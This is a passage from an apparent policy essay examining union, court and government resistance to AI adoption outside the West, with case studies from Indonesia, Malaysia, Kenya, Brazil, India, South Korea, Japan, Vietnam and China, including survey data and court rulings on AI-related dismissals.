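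Most of the groups also asked for terms rather than a ban, so it is unsurprising that they got terms. Only the Brazilian dubbing artists, and Hyundai's union in its first statement, came close to demanding that AI be kept out unless they agreed to it. More groups could make such demands as AI becomes able to do whole jobs. A voice actor who can live on licence fees has a reason to accept terms that require her consent and payment, but if one licensed voice can dub a thousand films, most other voice actors will have no licensing income.

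Automation may also make strikes less effective. Hyundai lost production of tens of thousands of vehicles in 2026 because it could not build them without its workers. If robots did 90% of the work in 2035, a strike by the workers doing the rest might still stop the line, but only if robots and managers could not cover their jobs for a week. Unions that want a say over automation have to get it while the company still needs their members. Hyundai's union has so far secured a promise of talks.

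## Restrictions by governments and courts, and what prompted them

Several governments outside the West have restricted AI products, sometimes faster than Western ones and often without any organised campaign. In January 2026, Indonesia's government cut off access to an AI chatbot in a country of more than 280 million people with one announcement. By contrast, a 60-hour strike by Hyundai's union did not keep robots out of the company's factories. The government restrictions count against the claim, part of the low-resistance assumption, that governments outside the West seldom restrict AI because few of their citizens ask them to. But most of the restrictions were narrow, and several ended within weeks.

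### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was available through his social network X. Around the new year, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and it often did, even when the pictures showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later, making them the first countries to do so (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*).

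Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). X replied mainly by pointing to the button users can press to report abuse. According to the state news agency Bernama, the regulator objected that this ignored the risks in the tool's design. This standard is fairly demanding, because a company can't meet it by deleting pictures after somebody complains.

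The blocks on Grok did not last long. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January after X confirmed that it had added safeguards, according to the regulator's statement in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator did not explain what the safeguards were. In *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026), the Daily Tribune asked whether the Philippines, which had announced its own block on 15 January, would check them before restoring access. Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, based on a letter in which X promised technical changes and stricter enforcement. An official warned that the ministry could block Grok again, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Malaysia had also started legal action against X and xAI on 13 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced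 commencement of legal action*, 2026).

Western authorities were slower. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation two days after Indonesia's block, and two American attorneys general sued Musk's companies over the images only in late November, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The slower procedures could penalize X more heavily, since the British regulator can fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. How much the Asian blocks achieved by themselves is hard to tell, because X had already limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, under pressure from many countries, and it tightened the rules again the following week.

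In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, Trajano (2026) attributes the blocks to the years of practice that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had in blocking pornography and gambling sites. Although Indonesia and Malaysia are mostly Muslim, she rejects religion as the explanation because other conservative societies had the same problem and did nothing comparable. The ministries also justified their decisions in secular terms. Indonesia's minister, for example, called sexual deepfakes a violation of human rights and dignity.

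Her argument shows that religion was not enough to produce a block, but it may still have mattered earlier. Indonesia has prosecuted people who sell explicit videos of themselves under a 2008 pornography law that Islamic parties and organisations had campaigned for. A government that has spent two decades building the means to keep pornography out will find it easy to use them on a chatbot, but much less natural to use them on an AI accountant.

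Public anger played some part, though nobody seems to have organised it. *Indonesia takes hard line against Elon Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026) describes outrage among users around the world and calls from Indonesian analysts for stricter laws. It also reports that Indonesia had courted Musk for years with offers of tax breaks and nickel concessions, but had received no major investment from Tesla or SpaceX. The government may therefore have felt that it had little to lose by annoying him, and might have been more patient with a major investor.

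### Worldcoin in Kenya and Indonesia

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, now called World. Its operators photograph people's faces and irises with a sphere called the Orb, then issue a digital identity that proves the holder is a human and not a bot. In many countries they paid people in cryptocurrency to take part. Disputes about World matter here because they concern what technology companies may take from poor people, and on what terms. However, World is not an AI model, and stopping it does little to slow AI.

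Kenya's data protection commissioner learned in March 2022 that Worldcoin was collecting sensitive data there without registration, and in June she ordered it to restrict processing. The project's lawyers replied in September that their clients would carry on, according to the judgment in Kenya Law's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025). The public launch followed in mid-2023. That August, thousands of Kenyans queued for an iris scan at a conference centre in Nairobi, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' iris data after High Court ruling* (2026). They received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $50). The government suspended the project within days.

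Five organisations, including the Law Society of Kenya and the Katiba Institute, which brings constitutional cases, then went to court. On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled that the project had broken the data protection law and violated the right to privacy. The judge held that consent bought with tokens was not freely given, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She ordered the companies to delete the data within seven days. The commissioner confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the ruling (Capital FM, *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans' Biometric Data by Worldcoin*, 2026).

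The project was probably popular with the people queuing at the conference centre, and none of the five organisations that challenged it in court had given it any data. The court let the organisations sue anyway, because Kenya's 2010 constitution allows anyone to bring a case in the public interest. Under a stricter rule, the case would have needed a plaintiff who had taken the money and regretted it. The judgment allows the project to scan Kenyans again if it registers, properly assesses the risks to privacy and stops offering tokens in exchange for consent.

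The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion partly as a victory over foreign exploitation. Its director, Nora Mbagathi, complained that Africans "are considered an extractable data source". This objection is about who profits from and controls the data, so it would be weaker against a Kenyan company that did the same thing with consent.

In Indonesia the government acted before any court did. On 4 May 2025, a day before the Kenyan ruling, the communications ministry suspended the project's registration after members of the public reported suspicious activity (Infobanknews' *Komdigi Suspends Worldcoin License* (2025)). An audit followed, and in June the ministry upheld the suspension. Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches* (2025) reports that officials had heard of recruitment among children, elderly people and people in remote areas. The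 officials ordered the company to stop scanning and to delete its iris codes, and made full compliance with Indonesian law a condition of its return.

Rich and poor places have objected to the project for similar reasons, with no visible gap between the West and everyone else. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) also lists actions in Hong Kong, the Philippines, Spain and Portugal. The Philippine privacy commission decided in October 2025 that tokens amounted to "undue influence", much as the Kenyan judge had. Brazil's data protection authority had banned payments for iris scans in January 2025.

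### Brazil's order against Meta, and its unfinished law

On 26 June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train AI on what people had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Six days later the data protection authority ordered it to stop, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The authority objected that Meta had explained the change badly, made it hard for users to refuse and included children's data. It had opened the case on its own initiative, although a consumer group, Idec, had also complained.

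Meta withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil in response, so the order temporarily reduced the adoption of AI as well as the supply of training data. The authority lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out form and exclude the accounts of under-18s. Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil that October.

In the European Union, Meta had paused similar plans in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and did not begin training on Europeans' posts until May 2025. The delay therefore lasted two months in Brazil and nearly a year in the EU.

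Brazil's legislators have been far slower to pass a general AI law than its regulator has been to act. In December 2024 the Senate passed a bill that would ban a few uses of AI, impose duties on high-risk ones and make developers pay for the copyrighted works they train on. Artists had lobbied for the payments. Before the vote, senators removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the list of high-risk systems after opposition from technology companies and right-wing parties.

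The bill has since been stuck in the lower house. In June 2026 the house's president postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put it off until after the October elections. During the campaign, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict rules on AI. The bill's rapporteur was still promoting it in August. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) quotes him on an opportunity that Brazil must not miss, which suggests that he does not see the bill as a way to hold AI back.

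Smaller bills have moved a little further. In June, a committee approved one that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that the same committee approved another that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use.

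Brazil's general AI bill had still not become law more than three years after a senator introduced it, even though Brazil seems a likely place outside the West for public unease about AI to lead to legislation. Brazilians are about as worried about AI as Greeks and Australians, and the country has rights groups, artists' associations and competitive elections.

### Driverless cars in India

Nitin Gadkari, India's minister for road transport, said in 2017 that he would not allow driverless cars, because a country with high unemployment should not adopt a technology that takes people's jobs. He repeated this in December 2023 and said that seven or eight million drivers could lose their jobs.

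Gadkari's refusal to allow driverless cars is the decision in this section most relevant to transformative AI. The others concern indecent pictures, personal data or labels, and companies can comply without making their products less capable. Gadkari objects to driverless cars because they would work, so his objection becomes stronger as they improve.

The minister does not seem to have been responding to a campaign. India has many drivers' unions, but they have mostly protested against the fares and commissions of ride-hailing apps, and in 2017 robot taxis were not close to arriving in Delhi. A minister who expects trouble from eight million voters may act before they have a reason to protest, so looking only for protests would miss this kind of resistance.

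The refusal has also cost Indian firms little. Suppose that a taxi firm pays a driver $3,000 a year, and that the sensors and computers for a driverless car cost $30,000 and last five years. The equipment would cost $6,000 a year, so the firm would keep its driver even without the minister's refusal. In a city where a driver costs $40,000 a year, the same equipment would pay for itself within a year. On these invented figures, Gadkari's position would affect Indian firms, and give them a reason to lobby against it, only once the equipment cost less than $15,000.

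India's position on self-driving vehicles is a statement of policy, not a specific ban, so a later minister could change course without repealing anything. Indian start-ups have already tested such vehicles. India could not protect most of its white-collar workers in the same way. The government can decide who or what drives a taxi in Delhi because the ride has to be provided there. But if it forbade call centres to use AI, their American clients could cancel the contracts and use AI at home, and the jobs would disappear anyway.

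### General AI laws in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

Several Asian countries now have general AI laws. The main purpose of those in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam is to speed up AI, so a count of "AI regulations" would overstate how much these countries restrict it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, label realistic fakes, and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the largest models reach, have extra safety duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act does not ban any kind of AI, an omission that Korean rights groups had criticised. Much of it covers research funding,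 data centres and help for small firms.

Japan's law, in full force since September 2025, is milder still and has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses, give advice and publish its findings. The official summary of the bill gave two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about AI. The government treated this anxiety as an obstacle to adoption and hoped some visible supervision would reduce it.

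Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, looks stricter on paper. It sorts AI systems by risk, requires checks on the high-risk ones and bans uses such as deceiving people with deepfakes or threatening national security. It also creates a fund to develop AI and lets firms try out new products under relaxed rules. Systems already running have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. Vietnam is a one-party state, and its officials wrote the law as part of a plan for economic growth.

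These laws might raise adoption if they work as intended. A Korean hospital that doesn't know whether it would be liable for an AI diagnosis may wait, and clear rules could shorten that wait. The laws could also slow AI slightly, since a start-up with five employees has to spend time on paperwork. Nobody can measure either effect yet, because the fines and deadlines have hardly begun to apply.

South Korea has been much tougher when people were angry about a specific harm. In 2024 it emerged that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake pornography of classmates, teachers and soldiers. Women demonstrated in Seoul, and within about a month parliament made even watching sexual deepfakes a crime. The AI Basic Act, by contrast, took years to pass, without much of a popular movement behind it.

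### Which causes produced which restrictions

| Decision | What prompted it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Sexual images, public anger, existing blocking powers | Access restored after about three weeks and 12 days |
| Worldcoin, Kenya | Regulator, then a lawsuit by civic groups | Data deleted, return possible on conditions |
| Worldcoin, Indonesia | Reports from the public, then an audit | No scanning until it complies, under a decision of June 2025 |
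| Meta's AI training, Brazil | Regulator, with a complaint by a consumer group | Order lifted in 2024 after two months |
| General AI bill, Brazil | Legislators, rights groups, artists | Delayed until after the October elections |
| Driverless cars, India | A minister's concern for drivers' jobs | Refusal stands as policy, without a specific ban |
| Sexual deepfakes, South Korea | Public anger and demonstrations | Crime since 2024 |
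| AI laws in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam | Governments that wanted growth and public confidence | In force, with weak or delayed penalties |

Organised groups clearly mattered in Kenya and in the Korean deepfake case, and they helped in Brazil. In the other restrictive cases, officials acted on scattered complaints or on their own judgment. So a low level of organised opposition doesn't mean that governments will place few restrictions on AI. Counting demonstrations in Jakarta in early January 2026, for example, would not have helped anyone predict that Indonesia was about to become the first country to block Grok.

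That weakens the low-resistance assumption less than it seems to, because the restrictions that officials imposed without much public pressure were also easy to satisfy. X wrote a letter, and Meta added a form and excluded children. Both companies were soon back, offering much the same AI as before. Interruptions of three weeks or two months hardly count against the argument that AI will spread outside the West with little delay.

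These cases also make restriction look more common than it is, because a ministry's decision not to restrict a chatbot does not make the news.

### Two readings of trust in government

In surveys, internet users in Indonesia, Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia report unusually high trust in government to regulate AI. People draw opposite conclusions from this finding.

Public trust in government may make AI easier both to deploy and to restrict. If citizens believe that officials have checked a system, they may not protest when it scans their faces or assesses their taxes, and the government could put AI into every public office while a distrusted Western government is still facing court challenges. Citizens who trust their ministry's judgment may also accept the sudden removal of a popular app. A trusted government could therefore restrict AI more effectively than a distrusted one,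 if it chose to.

The Grok blocks seem to favour the second reading, since Indonesia and Malaysia, both high-trust countries, acted first and met little resistance. Brazil is a reason to doubt it, because trust there is below average and its regulator still stopped Meta in six days. All three countries had an agency with the legal power to issue an order at once and argue about it later. Brazil's AI bill, which needed a majority in both houses, moved slowly even though the public was the same.

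It is also unclear how far Indonesians consented. Few people anywhere would publicly defend a tool for undressing strangers in photographs, so the absence of protest is weak evidence of trust. Some Indonesians object to how the same ministry uses its powers. anoni.net's *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026) reports that two civic groups had counted 127 removed or restricted pieces of social media content by 8 November 2026, and attributed 94 of them to the ministry's requests. The ministry offered to compare records and said it was preparing a system of public notices. People who trust the ministry to remove a harmful chatbot within a day may not trust it with the power to remove a critic's post.

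A harder test would be a restriction that took away something people valued. Kenya's suspension of Worldcoin came closest, because people in the queue missed out on about $50 each. If Indonesia blocked the chatbot that millions of its students use for homework, and most of them accepted the block, that would be good evidence that trust lets governments restrict AI with public consent.

India's national government introduced face recognition for food rations on schedule despite protests from childcare workers, but one of its ministers refused to allow driverless cars, to protect drivers. What each department stood to gain or lose probably explains the difference. Face recognition could reduce fraudulent claims for rations, while driverless cars could put millions of drivers out of work. Most Indians trust their country to regulate AI, which may have made both decisions safer for the politicians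 who took them, but that trust can't explain why they pushed one technology and refused the other.

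## China: approval, complaint and state response

People who argue that Western restraint would only move AI elsewhere usually mean that it would move to China. China builds its own leading models, and its government wants AI in almost every part of the economy. Its internet users were more excited about AI than those of any other country in the 2026 Ipsos survey. Yet about half of the Chinese respondents expected AI to take their job within five years, and Chinese taxi drivers, illustrators, novelists and dismissed employees have challenged some use of AI.

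### The case that resistance is weak

Early in 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, which generates realistic video. Some Hollywood film-makers said their jobs were becoming obsolete, but Jia Zhangke, one of China's best-known directors, made a short film with it and said he wasn't worried about technology replacing cinema. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) opens with this contrast and cites the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which 69 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

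The newspaper attributes approval of AI in China partly to everyday experience. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have built AI into the apps people use to find restaurants, buy shoes and avoid hospital queues. Many people in China also associate technology with the rise in their living standards and are proud that their country can compete with the United States. Some parents told the newspaper that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not permit harmful ones.

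The government promotes AI heavily. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus". According to The New York Times, its targets are for AI to reach over 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the 2030 target more narrowly, as the penetration rate of "next-generation intelligent terminals and agents". A phone with an AI assistant would presumably count, so China could reach 90 percent without automating many jobs. Progress in industry is harder to judge. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but not how much they used it.

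Opponents of AI also have few ways to organise. China doesn't permit independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and state media have compared taxi drivers' worries about their jobs to the Luddite movement. Visible resistance would therefore be low in China even if many people disliked AI.

### The layoffs of the 1990s

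In Asterisk, Zilan Qian offers a bleaker explanation for China's apparent optimism. In the late 1990s the government let many state-owned firms shrink, merge or collapse, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. They included half of the 300,000 industrial workers in Tiexi, an industrial district in the northeastern city of Shenyang. These workers lost more than their wages, because state firms also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. The government offered allowances and retraining, but the money was often too little or never arrived. Meanwhile the southern coast was getting rich, and many people concluded that anyone who couldn't find new work was lazy or incapable.

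According to Qian, Chinese people learned from this that nobody can stop an economic transformation and that the only safe response is to adapt before others do. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality, the fear that each new opportunity may be the final one. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 thousands, including retirees, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones, despite repeated state warnings about its security. Someone who queued could sincerely tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and also be terrified of it.

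If Qian is right, adoption in China depends less on enthusiasm than the polls suggest, because people who came to dislike AI would keep adopting it for fear of falling behind. That fear would be a better reason to expect weak resistance than a high approval rating, which could fall.

But in March 2002 tens of thousands of laid-off workers demonstrated in the northeastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing, mostly over money they believed their firms owed them. In Liaoyang the authorities jailed two of the leaders but also paid workers some of what they were owed. People who remember this may have concluded that protest is dangerous, or that it sometimes works.

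Mass layoffs do not reliably lead to enthusiasm for technology. Poland and Hungary also went through them in the 1990s, when their state industries collapsed, yet only 44 percent of Poles and 42 percent of Hungarians told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products excited them, compared with 83 percent of Chinese respondents. China's much faster growth may explain the difference. Qian gives weight to that growth, but this makes it hard to tell how much the memory of the layoffs adds to Chinese enthusiasm.

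### What people may hide from pollsters

Chinese respondents may also be hiding opinions that are risky to express and publicly stating ones they do not hold, which is called preference falsification. Political scientists estimate it with list experiments, in which respondents do not have to reveal their answer to the sensitive question.

Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in one group see, for example, three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group do the same with those three statements plus a fourth, such as "I support the Communist Party". Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts gives the share who agree with the fourth statement. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.5, about 70 percent support the party. If 95 percent say they do when asked directly, an estimated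 25 percent are hiding their view.

Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China. Direct questions produced 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points more support for the regime than the lists. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the party was over 90 percent when they asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent when they used lists. They think real support could be lower still, since some people may not trust even a list. But lists can also understate support, because people given a longer list may count carelessly and leave out a statement they agree with.

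There is no sound basis for subtracting 25 points from the Chinese figures for AI, which would reduce excitement from 83 to 58 percent, still far above the American 33 percent. How much people hide depends on how dangerous the honest answer is. Someone who says that AI makes them nervous has not criticised the Communist Party, and 40 percent of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that it did. But AI is a national priority, so some people may be more careful about criticising it than they would be about criticising an ordinary product.

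A list experiment about AI in China would help, but nobody seems to have published one. It would need a large sample, because even with 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, roughly three times that of a direct question put to 1,000 people.

Even a perfect list experiment would miss some of the state's influence, because censorship affects what people believe as well as what they are willing to say. Someone who has never seen a report of a robotaxi crash may sincerely think robotaxis are safe. A list experiment also wouldn't resolve Qian's complaint that most survey questions can't distinguish people who like AI from people who think they have no choice but to use it.

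### More people expect AI to take their job

The Chinese answers to Ipsos changed considerably in a year:

| Share of Chinese respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited by AI products | 80% | 83% |
| Nervous about AI products | 34% | 40% |
| Think AI is likely to replace their job within five years | 43% | 52% |
| Think AI will make their job better | 62% | 71% |
| Think AI will make the job market better | 44% | 55% |

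The share of people in China who expect AI to replace their job rose by 9 points, the largest rise in any country that Ipsos surveyed in both years and probably too large to be chance. In Thailand and Indonesia, where more people expected to be replaced, the share fell by 5 and 10 points respectively.

The increase in fears doesn't show that people in China turned against AI, because hopes rose as much. More Chinese respondents also thought that AI would improve their own job and the job market. One possible reason for both increases is that AI improved and people came to expect larger effects of every kind. Consistent with this, the share who thought AI would change how they do their job rose from 80 to 87 percent. Another possible reason is that the 2026 sample included more people who use AI at work.

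Still, half of a fairly urban and educated sample expected to lose their jobs, which is serious in a country where youth unemployment is already close to 17 percent, according to Asterisk. Bai Guo, a professor in Shanghai, told The New York Times in March that dangers such as unemployment still felt remote. If people come to see them as close, it is unclear whether their fear of being left behind will outweigh their anger at losing work.

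### Robotaxis in Wuhan

Taxi drivers have resisted AI more openly than any other Chinese workers. Apollo Go, a robotaxi service run by the technology company Baidu, began operating in Wuhan in August 2022. By mid-2024 it had more than 500 cars there and was gaining customers quickly. Local taxi drivers petitioned the transport authority to limit the use of Apollo Go, according to Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers*. The losses reported at that point were modest, with four of one firm's 159 taxis having stopped operating since April because of falling income.

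The complaint spread because so many people depend on driving. According to Business Reporter, China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, many of whom had no better option in a weak economy, up from 4.4 million two years earlier. In July 2024, discussion of job losses from robotaxis rose to the top of social media searches, with hashtags such as "Are driverless cars stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods?" An Apollo Go car had recently hit a pedestrian, and Sixth Tone reported that Wuhan's authorities responded to "rumors" about the service.

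Some prominent academics took the drivers' side. China Policy reports that Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, argued that creating jobs should come before technological progress while times were hard, and that the economist Nie Huihua called ride-hailing the last hope of the unemployed. Such criticism appears acceptable in China as long as it concerns livelihoods and timing. The Jamestown Foundation also describes sceptics among the Chinese elite who worry about AI's effects on labour and about wasted investment.

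City officials in Wuhan responded to the drivers' protests in 2024 by telling Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures, according to *(Robots) serve the people*, an article about automation in China. The reported order did not limit the number of cars. The officials may have been trying to calm the drivers by making the robotaxis' growth less visible.

Real restrictions came two years later, for a different reason. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a fault in Apollo Go's cloud system stopped many of its cars in the middle of Wuhan's roads. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, one stranded passenger said he had called customer service more than twenty times before anyone answered. Apollo Go suspended its service in the city the next day. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu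 outage* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* reports that robotaxi companies could not add cars, start pilot projects or enter new cities.

The halt lasted only a few months. China was authorising robotaxis again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents de Wuhan*), and Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan in early August. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had permission to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, 2026, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*).

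A single software failure stopped the expansion of robotaxis across the country, after drivers had complained about their jobs for two years without stopping them. The drivers' anger may have made officials more nervous about the failure, but the reported reasons for the halt all concern stranded passengers and blocked roads.

### Illustrators and web novelists

Chinese artists, like Japanese illustrators and voice actors, have objected to AI largely because companies used their work without asking. In 2023 illustrators on the social network Xiaohongshu accused the company of using their pictures to train an image generator called Trik. Some stopped posting new work or posted "No AI" images instead, and four sued in Beijing.

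Web novelists won a quicker concession. In July 2024 writers on Fanqie, a ByteDance platform for serial fiction, discovered a contract clause that let the company train AI on their books. Many complained publicly, and some threatened to stop writing for Fanqie. Within days the platform let authors cancel the clause. The writers had some power over the platform because its readers expect new chapters every day.

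Officials had little reason to suppress these protests, since the artists blamed particular companies and did not attack the state's plans for AI. But the concession only gave authors a say over their own books. A company can still train a model on other people's work, and that model can compete with the authors who objected.

### Dismissals that employers blame on AI

Chinese courts and arbitrators have sided with several employees who lost their jobs to AI. In the best-known case, a man surnamed Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022. He checked the accuracy of answers from large language models and filtered out illegal content, for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When the models took over most of this work, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him.

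The dispute was over whether adopting AI counted as a "major change in the objective circumstances", which allows an employer to end a contract early under Chinese law. eHangzhou reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that it did not, because the phrase typically covers events such as a relocation or merger. The court also considered the 40 percent pay cut unreasonable. The company had already lost in arbitration and in a district court before losing this appeal.

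In a similar case in Beijing, an arbitration panel ruled in favour of a man who collected map data. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen AI to stay competitive and could not make its employee bear the consequences. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) mentions several such disputes in Chinese cities. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case just before International Workers' Day, in a collection about protecting both AI companies and workers, so it evidently wanted other employers to take note.

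In practice, the ruling makes replacing workers with AI more expensive but does not ban it, as headlines such as *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) suggest. Normal severance pay in China is about one month's wages for each year of service, and a worker dismissed unlawfully can claim double. A clerk with three years' service who earns 10,000 yuan a month could therefore claim 60,000 yuan. If her employer replaced her with software that costs almost nothing to run, it would recover that money in six months.

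The rulings also don't protect people who are never hired. A company that wants fewer clerks can stop recruiting and wait for its current ones to leave. That leaves fewer jobs for recent graduates, who can't bring a case because they have no contract.

### From a wildlife park to national rules on face recognition

Face recognition is the clearest case in China of a personal complaint leading to national regulation. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told annual pass holders they would have to register their faces to get in. Guo Bing, a law professor with a pass, sued. In 2020 a court ordered the park to pay him 1,038 yuan (about $160) and delete his facial data, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered it to delete his fingerprints too. Neither court told other businesses to stop using face recognition.

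The case attracted wide attention because many people shared his irritation. In a 2019 survey by a research centre at the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, 74 percent of respondents wanted the option of proving their identity in older ways. In March 2021 state television exposed shops that had secretly recorded customers' faces. That July the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that let residents demand an alternative to facial recognition for entering their housing estates, and a general privacy law took effect in November.

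National rules specifically on face recognition have been in force since June 2025. Businesses may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, and nobody may install it in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets. Organisations that store face data on 100,000 people or more must register with the authorities. The rules took effect more than five years after Guo filed his lawsuit, and the exposé and the privacy law probably mattered as much as the lawsuit did.

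The rules mostly restrict businesses such as shops, property managers and wildlife parks. Cameras in public places remain legal where they are necessary for public security, and the rules exempt research and the training of algorithms. The government therefore gave people some protection from companies without giving up much of its own surveillance or slowing the technology's development.

### How the government deals with discontent

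In Wuhan in 2024, officials largely overrode the drivers' objections, letting the service continue while trying to make it less conspicuous. But the authorities channelled complaints about dismissals and face recognition into courts and regulations, where people could win something from a company without challenging national policy. Companies and local governments also try to give workers whose jobs are threatened a stake in the new technology. For example, the food delivery company Meituan has begun training couriers in Shanghai to help operate its delivery drones, and some local governments have helped taxi drivers buy electric cars, which also supported local carmakers.

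More recently the central government has started to anticipate discontent. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for better assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI on employment*. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs to ease workers' worries, the South China Morning Post reported. In March an analyst at the consultancy Plenum still thought that the government cared more about advancing AI than about preventing job losses, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*. Under a later employment plan for 2026 to 2030, the state will monitor how AI creates and eliminates jobs, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*.

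The promised guidelines appeared on 23 October 2026 and contain 18 tasks. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe them as an attempt to limit layoffs before they happen. According to the full Chinese text, published by the business news outlet Yicai, officials are to favour AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and to be cautious about its scope, intensity and pace in labour-intensive industries. If AI projects need state permission to enter a market and could cause large job losses, officials must assess the risk to employment as part of their review. In other fields they should do so as circumstances allow.

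These instructions allow a lot of discretion. The text encourages but doesn't require companies to warn workers in advance and to try out a "buffer period" before unemployment. A poor risk assessment doesn't automatically stop a project, and the main response is for officials to help the affected workers find other jobs. Much of the document promotes AI, with loans for firms that create jobs and support for AI start-ups. Some Chinese experts want stricter rules. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government institute, suggested regulating job displacement that brings no corresponding benefit to society, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*.

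The effect on the speed of adoption will probably vary by sector. A mayor who fears a taxi strike can cite the guidelines to justify approving 200 robotaxis when a company wanted 2,000. The guidelines would hardly affect an accountant who uses a chatbot, or an exporter who would lose foreign customers to a more automated rival. Factories may also adopt AI faster than services, because China's workforce is ageing and the government wants AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, many of which are industrial.

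None of these measures slows the development of more capable models. The drivers, clerks and novelists objected to particular uses of AI, and the authorities responded with rules about those uses. A Chinese company could still train a system capable of doing most office work while courts awarded severance pay to clerks replaced by AI. The narrow scope of these rules matters more than the approval ratings to the argument that China would go ahead if the West held back.

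Public discontent in China could still delay transformative AI's effect on the whole economy, as public distrust has delayed genetically modified food there. China's leaders can also slow AI down abruptly. In 2026 they halted the expansion of an entire industry within weeks of problems on a single evening in Wuhan, without needing a new law. They might do the same if millions of drivers lost their income at once. But there is no known case so far of Chinese officials rejecting an effective AI system because it would put people out of work.

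## What happened with earlier technologies

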